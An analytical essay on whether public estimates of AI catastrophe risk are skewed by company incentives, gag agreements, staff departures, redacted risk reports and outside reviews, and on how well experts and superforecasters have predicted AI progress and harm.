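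If warning about AI danger helps a company attract money, we might expect Anthropic to emphasize the danger to investors. Mowshowitz read the original version of its share prospectus, from October 2026, and concluded that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", with only a brief mention of existential risk. He believes the danger is very great, so almost any ordinary prospectus would seem to him to understate it, and Anthropic may use a different pitch for customers. Still, the prospectus is some evidence against the theory that the warnings are marketing. Even if Anthropic did profit from them, that would not show that its staff's estimates are too high, because a company can profit from a warning that its staff sincerely believe.

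### Contracts that kept people quiet

The clearest evidence that AI companies have suppressed criticism came in May 2024, when Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that banned them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and from revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, thought he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company then released most former employees from the ban.

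Two months later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had also banned criticism. He said Anthropic had never tied the ban to shares, had stopped using it and would not enforce it against anyone who raised safety concerns.

Terms like these push public estimates down because they forbid criticism and allow praise. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that he saw a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. If he had signed such terms, one of the highest estimates from a former OpenAI employee might never have become public.

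That month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because these mostly cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them involved conduct that was still legal. They asked companies to stop banning criticism, to set up anonymous channels for concerns and not to retaliate against people who went public after those channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

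Six of the eight former employees who signed gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did. The numbers are tiny, but we would expect this pattern if people feared for their jobs. Since January 2026, a California law has protected some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to managers, but not those who go to the press.

### The departures of Coxon and Robinson

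By 2026, employees of AI companies were criticizing their employers much more openly. Jacob Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he helped to train new models. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not claim it was fake. He also argued that researchers saw the hazards clearly but carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped.

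In the best-known response from inside Anthropic, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was "correct", and that although Anthropic was trying its best, it did not yet have a plan for solving alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and he argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main objection, that OpenAI works by trial and error, fixing its safeguards after it finds problems, which "guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures get bigger as AI systems become more capable.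 OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. That is compatible with Robinson's objection, which was to relying on improvements that come after a failure.

OpenAI had also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that the news site TechCrunch reported no connection between those dismissals and Robinson's resignation. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, colleagues might have become more careful about what they said.

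Hubinger's post is hard to reconcile with the claim that staff cannot speak. He held a senior position when he gave a figure above 10% and said that his employer had no plan, about seven weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus. But a senior researcher has more protection than a new hire. Anthropic also presents itself as unusually concerned about safety, so a frightening estimate fits its image better than that of most companies. And "above 10%" is only a lower bound, which someone who believed 12% or 60% could give truthfully.

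An employee may be free to give a personal probability, which reveals no trade secrets, but not to describe the unpublished experiments behind it. Outsiders then can't tell whether the number is reasonable.

### Who leaves and who stays

On October 8, a month after Coxon resigned, Bengio urged safety-focused employees of the leading AI companies to leave. He granted that they had real reasons to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with its main purpose there, which was to make the next model easier to release.

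If the most worried employees followed Bengio's advice, the average estimate among those who remained would fall, as in the entry model, and it could fall a lot in a small safety team. A later survey might then show that the company's safety experts were less worried on average, even though the risk had not changed.

However, the people who leave may not be the most worried. In a statement to *Time* that Bengio quotes, Coxon described colleagues who saw "a decent chance the whole thing just spirals out of control" but stayed, believing the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Benton reports that many former colleagues at Anthropic are "terrified" of the risks of what they are building. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but kept his job. Two people who both put the risk at 30% can still disagree about whether working inside an AI company raises or lowers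 it.

No public data compare the estimates of people who leave AI companies with those of people who stay. The people whose departures are reported are also a selected group, because someone who quits after finding the safety team too alarmist is unlikely to get news coverage. Anthropic's August poll of its staff did not include a question about catastrophe. An outside organization could collect these data by anonymously asking every employee once a year for the probability of catastrophe, and asking the same question of everyone who leaves.

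### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

AI companies also make official statements about risk, which outside reviewers can sometimes compare with private evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk could still have been very low.

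Anthropic published another report in August that included unflattering findings, which is evidence that the company is not determined to hide bad news. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

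Anthropic was less frank about how much AI was speeding up its own research. It told the public that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report. There, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

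A landlord who describes a rent of $1,970 as "less than $2,000" is telling the truth, but a tenant who hears only that might expect to pay $1,500. Anthropic had some defense for its wording, since it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the public version left out the company's doubt about whether the true figure was above or below two.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for research progressing twice as fast as before. The threshold applies only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup and the trend seems likely to lead to even more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed this threshold by July 15. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at both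 organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The August report is therefore evidence that a company softened its public statements about the pace of its research, but not that it understated the probability of a catastrophe. Faster research would, however, leave less time to solve safety problems.

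METR published its own estimate of the speedup on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration.

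Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic explained that the redacted information could accelerate other AI developers. Brinsa reports that McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but gave the same reason for them and argued that the details were also commercially sensitive. A company would want to keep such details secret whether it was worried about a race or wanted to win it.

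METR could see the redacted evidence, so the redactions don't by themselves bias its conclusions in either direction. But readers have to fill the gaps with their own views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the findings as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, AI research could be less than a year from running largely without people. Brinsa instead emphasizes that under other reasonable assumptions, the benchmark data imply a speedup of 1.1 to 2.9 times.

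Outside reviewers have incentives too. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it used Anthropic's models for free and needs the company's cooperation to do similar work again. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review for METR or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, but reviewers who know that a company can block publication might soften criticism in advance.

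Selection could instead push reviewers toward higher estimates of risk. Before starting a job at METR, Benton wrote that humanity might not survive the arrival of AI systems smarter than any human. If METR mostly attracts people with such views, its staff may be quicker to see danger than typical AI researchers. That would make its agreement that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk more persuasive.

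### A safety threshold in a share prospectus

On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its prospectus that the threshold had been met. Zinner quotes the company as saying that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The safety policy allows this because the threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects the doubling. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements can both be true because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the direction of the company's research.

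Here Anthropic disclosed a warning sign earlier than its current models required, which is the opposite of reticence. The law may be part of the reason, because investors can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have good reason to include every one. Anthropic does not seem to have used the decision for publicity, since Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

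Fast research also appeals to many investors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals otherwise. The same sentence in the prospectus could therefore alarm a safety researcher and attract a shareholder. Anthropic has not published which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, so it is hard to tell whether its expectations are too high or too low.

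In an earlier draft of the prospectus, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. In another draft, on November 2, it added that this had already occurred. A company can underestimate what is happening in its own work even when it has no wish to mislead anyone, as can the builders of rockets and reactors.

### Tobacco reviews and climate projections

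Other fields have better data on how much an author's affiliations can matter. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 reached that conclusion. After adjustment for article quality and other differences, the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 88 times as high for authors with tobacco ties. Because the sample was small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 477.

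Passive smoking is harmful, so we can work out how informative these verdicts would have been to someone who did not know that. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that it is harmful, and assumes that every reviewer would call a harmless substance "not harmful". A "not harmful" verdict from an author without tobacco ties should lower that probability to about 12%. The same verdict from an author with tobacco ties should lower it only to about 48%, so the reader should ignore it but not treat it as a sign of danger.

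The same reasoning applies when an AI company says its product is safe. If the company would say so whether or not it was true, we learn almost nothing from the statement, and much more from the judgment of a reviewer with access to the evidence.

The factor of 88 compares the odds that two groups of authors will reach a verdict, not the odds of a catastrophe, so it can't be used to correct an AI estimate. Multiplying the odds of a 5% estimate by 88 would give a risk of 82%, which no evidence supports. Barnes and Bero also could not separate authors the industry had persuaded from authors it had chosen because they were already skeptical. AI company leaders do not behave much like the tobacco industry's authors either, since several have publicly put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more.

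Scientists can also understate a danger without a financial incentive to do so. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction*, argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they value restraint and fear accusations of alarmism, and so demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a mild one. One of their main examples was sea level. The 2001 central projection from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, implied a rise of slightly under 2 millimeters a year from the early 1990s, but satellites measured about 3.3 millimeters a year.

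In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s, but it left out future rapid changes in ice sheet flow because it saw no adequate basis for estimating them. Anyone who read the range as a complete estimate was in effect counting those changes as zero. Reactor risk assessments have the same problem.

The main weakness of this argument is that Brysse and colleagues chose their examples, and climate scientists have done better on other questions. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 past projections of global temperature with later measurements. Ten matched the measurements, and 14 did after the researchers corrected for differences between the projected and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. They found no general tendency to predict too little or too much warming. Even a projection that was too low doesn't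 prove reticence, because the scientists may have believed it. A researcher would need evidence that they privately expected something worse.

The culture that Brysse and colleagues describe probably exists among academic AI researchers, who also risk ridicule if they sound alarmist. It may be weaker in the AI safety community, where Narayanan and Kapoor think a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. Even where the culture exists, its effect may be modest. The sea-level projection was too low by a factor of about 1.7, and correcting an error of that size would raise an AI estimate of 10% to 17%. The superforecasters' 0.38% would rise to about 0.6%, still far below the estimates of most people who work on AI safety.

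## Accuracy of forecasts that can now be checked

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human extinction by 2100, but many of the people who made one also predicted how well AI systems would do on particular tests by the mid-2020s, and those predictions can now be checked. A group that repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did may also have underestimated the danger. There is good evidence that most forecasters underestimated the speed of progress, but much less evidence that the same error affects their estimates of harm.

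The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting contest from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. By the second year the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

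### The tournament's short-term questions

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute has now scored the 38 whose outcomes are known. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
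| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters more so. If the four results were independent, the experts' probability that all four would occur would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. But the rapid improvement of large language models probably explains most of each result. If the four amount to a single surprise, the experts' advantage is closer to a factor of three.

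The climate questions suggest another reason for caution about the AI experts' advantage. Climate specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have understood AI better, or they may have had specialists' usual optimism about their own field, which happened to be justified for AI.

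Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Most superforecasters earned the title in a geopolitical forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). A habit of expecting little change may help them forecast geopolitics but make their AI forecasts less accurate.

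The institute also found that the more accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about extinction. Every correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term risk estimates was close to zero. This weakens any argument that uses forecasting skill to support a high or a low estimate. It is a weak test of AI knowledge in particular, because the accuracy scores combined AI with climate and weapons. The next questions resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

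### Eighteen months of forecasts

The tournament ended before ChatGPT was released, which partly excuses its participants for missing what followed, but people forecasting in 2025 had less excuse. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

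Some of the misses were very large. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was more bullish than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd puts it at $100 billion by July. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026. (Todd links to a results file for ESPAI's 2024 wave as the source, so some of that wave's results are public after all.)

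Todd started with an article he had published in March 2025 and his own answers on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public regularly surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute. He then added other people's answers to the same questions and some well-known outside predictions, so these forecasts are not a random sample. Someone who started with forecasts about the wider economy would have found less to criticize, because most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now.

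Scoring forecasts early makes it more likely that they will be judged too low, because a model can beat a December forecast in July, but a forecast can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies, for example, is still open and may turn out to be too high. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has the same problem, because it scored ten predictions five months early, after two of them already seemed too cautious. Early scoring can't explain the FrontierMath result, though, since AI had nearly tripled the predicted score three months before the deadline.

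How accurate company leaders' forecasts appear depends heavily on how they are scored. Todd found that events they predicted within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions, counted one success among five settled forecasts. This kind of scoring treats a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk each had a miss, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete.

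### Forecasters who were already worried

If worry leads people to exaggerate, worried forecasters might overestimate how fast AI will advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides a test. It analyzed survey predictions from 421 people, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

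The forecasts were fairly accurate. The median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters overestimated AI scores on a software-fixing test (88% forecast, 81% actual) and underestimated them on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual). They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

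One of the most worried groups overestimated the pace of AI progress for a while. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Part of that gap was to be expected, because the scenario described the outcome its writers thought most likely, while their median dates were later. According to Todd, progress later reached 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

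In November 2026 the group found that its forecast had been too slow on one important measure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models to calculate that AI's contribution to the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. They called this "very unexpected". Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that AI could replace a company's human researchers before 2029. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. Within a year, the group had been too fast on one measure and too slow on another, so its record does not support a fixed correction in either direction.

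### Revised expectations in 2026

The superforecasters seem to have learned from their misses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May survey of the panel, which repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's impact by 2040. The question used a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's barely changed.

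The survey also collected dates for artificial general intelligence, defined as affordable AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%.

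Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than experts do. Their median date for AI to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. Both groups may still underestimate the pace of progress. They predicted that AI would complete tasks of up to about three and a half hours at the same reliability by the end of 2026, and a model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

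### From speed to danger

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel for the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert said 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said faster progress adds risk because it leaves governments and companies less time to adapt.

Those answers limit how much an error about the speed of progress can change an expert's estimate of the overall risk. An expert who gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80% would put that risk at 3.6%. Becoming certain of rapid progress would raise the estimate to 10%, a little under three times as high. That increase is large, but much smaller than the gaps between the most and least worried groups.

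However, the scenarios may be too similar. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…* (2025), argues that even the panel's slow scenario has AI at or near human-level general intelligence by the end of 2030. The institute describes AI in that scenario as merely a capable assistant. If the critic is right, the risk in a truly slow world would be below 2%, and mistakes about the speed of AI progress would matter more than the calculation suggests.

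When superforecasters in the 2022 tournament assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk rose only to 1%, still a sixth of the experts' figure. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what powerful AI would do rather than when it would arrive, so a superforecaster who now expects it sooner could keep a low estimate without contradiction.

Someone who correctly forecasts the speed of AI progress can still be wrong about the harm. In 1976 American health experts correctly identified a new strain of swine flu but wrongly expected it to spread. With AI, some panelists expected early disasters to bring protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the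 survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because the models were already out, but it suggests that governments can react quickly.

Still, someone who was badly wrong about AI progress has reason to trust their general picture of AI less. Like any doubt about the reasoning behind an estimate, this should raise a very low estimate of catastrophe, but it doesn't make clear whether an estimate of 10% should go up or down.

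### Predictions of harm

Scored predictions of harm itself would be the best evidence, but there are few, and nobody seems to have compared worried and unworried forecasters on the same ones. The closest substitute is a set of questions in the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analyzed, about whether OpenAI's models would reach a higher risk level under the company's own safety framework. The mostly worried respondents gave a median chance of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risk level rose in all three categories.

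Someone who had answered 50% to every question would have scored slightly better, by the usual method of averaging the squared errors. The poor score came from the error on the weapons question. Many respondents doubted, probably correctly, that a model could devise a truly new threat, but they overlooked that a model could also reach the higher level by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. So a worried group underestimated a dangerous ability, but three questions are far too few to establish a pattern, and the levels describe what a model could help someone do, not harm that anyone has done.

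The same respondents overestimated public alarm. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Some of the highest forecasts came from people who thought job losses and safety fears would make AI a major public issue that year. Worried participants in the 2022 tournament had also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

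Forecasts of actual damage can be checked over the next few years. The panel's median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow, and to $31 billion if it is rapid. The panel's forecasts imply about a one-in-six chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2031. Superforecasters think such an event is slightly more likely than experts do, so their low estimates of extinction risk do not come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

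Forecasts of rarer disasters will remain hard to score. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one, so a decade without one would hardly help anyone choose between the two rates.

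Experiments can provide an answer sooner. The research group Active Site ran a randomized trial to test whether access to language models helps novices do laboratory work in molecular biology. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports predictions of the results by 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The forecasters also stated in advance how different results would change their estimates of biological risk. Researchers can therefore check whether a forecaster was wrong about what AI can do and, if so, hold them to the change in their risk estimate that they said the result would justify.
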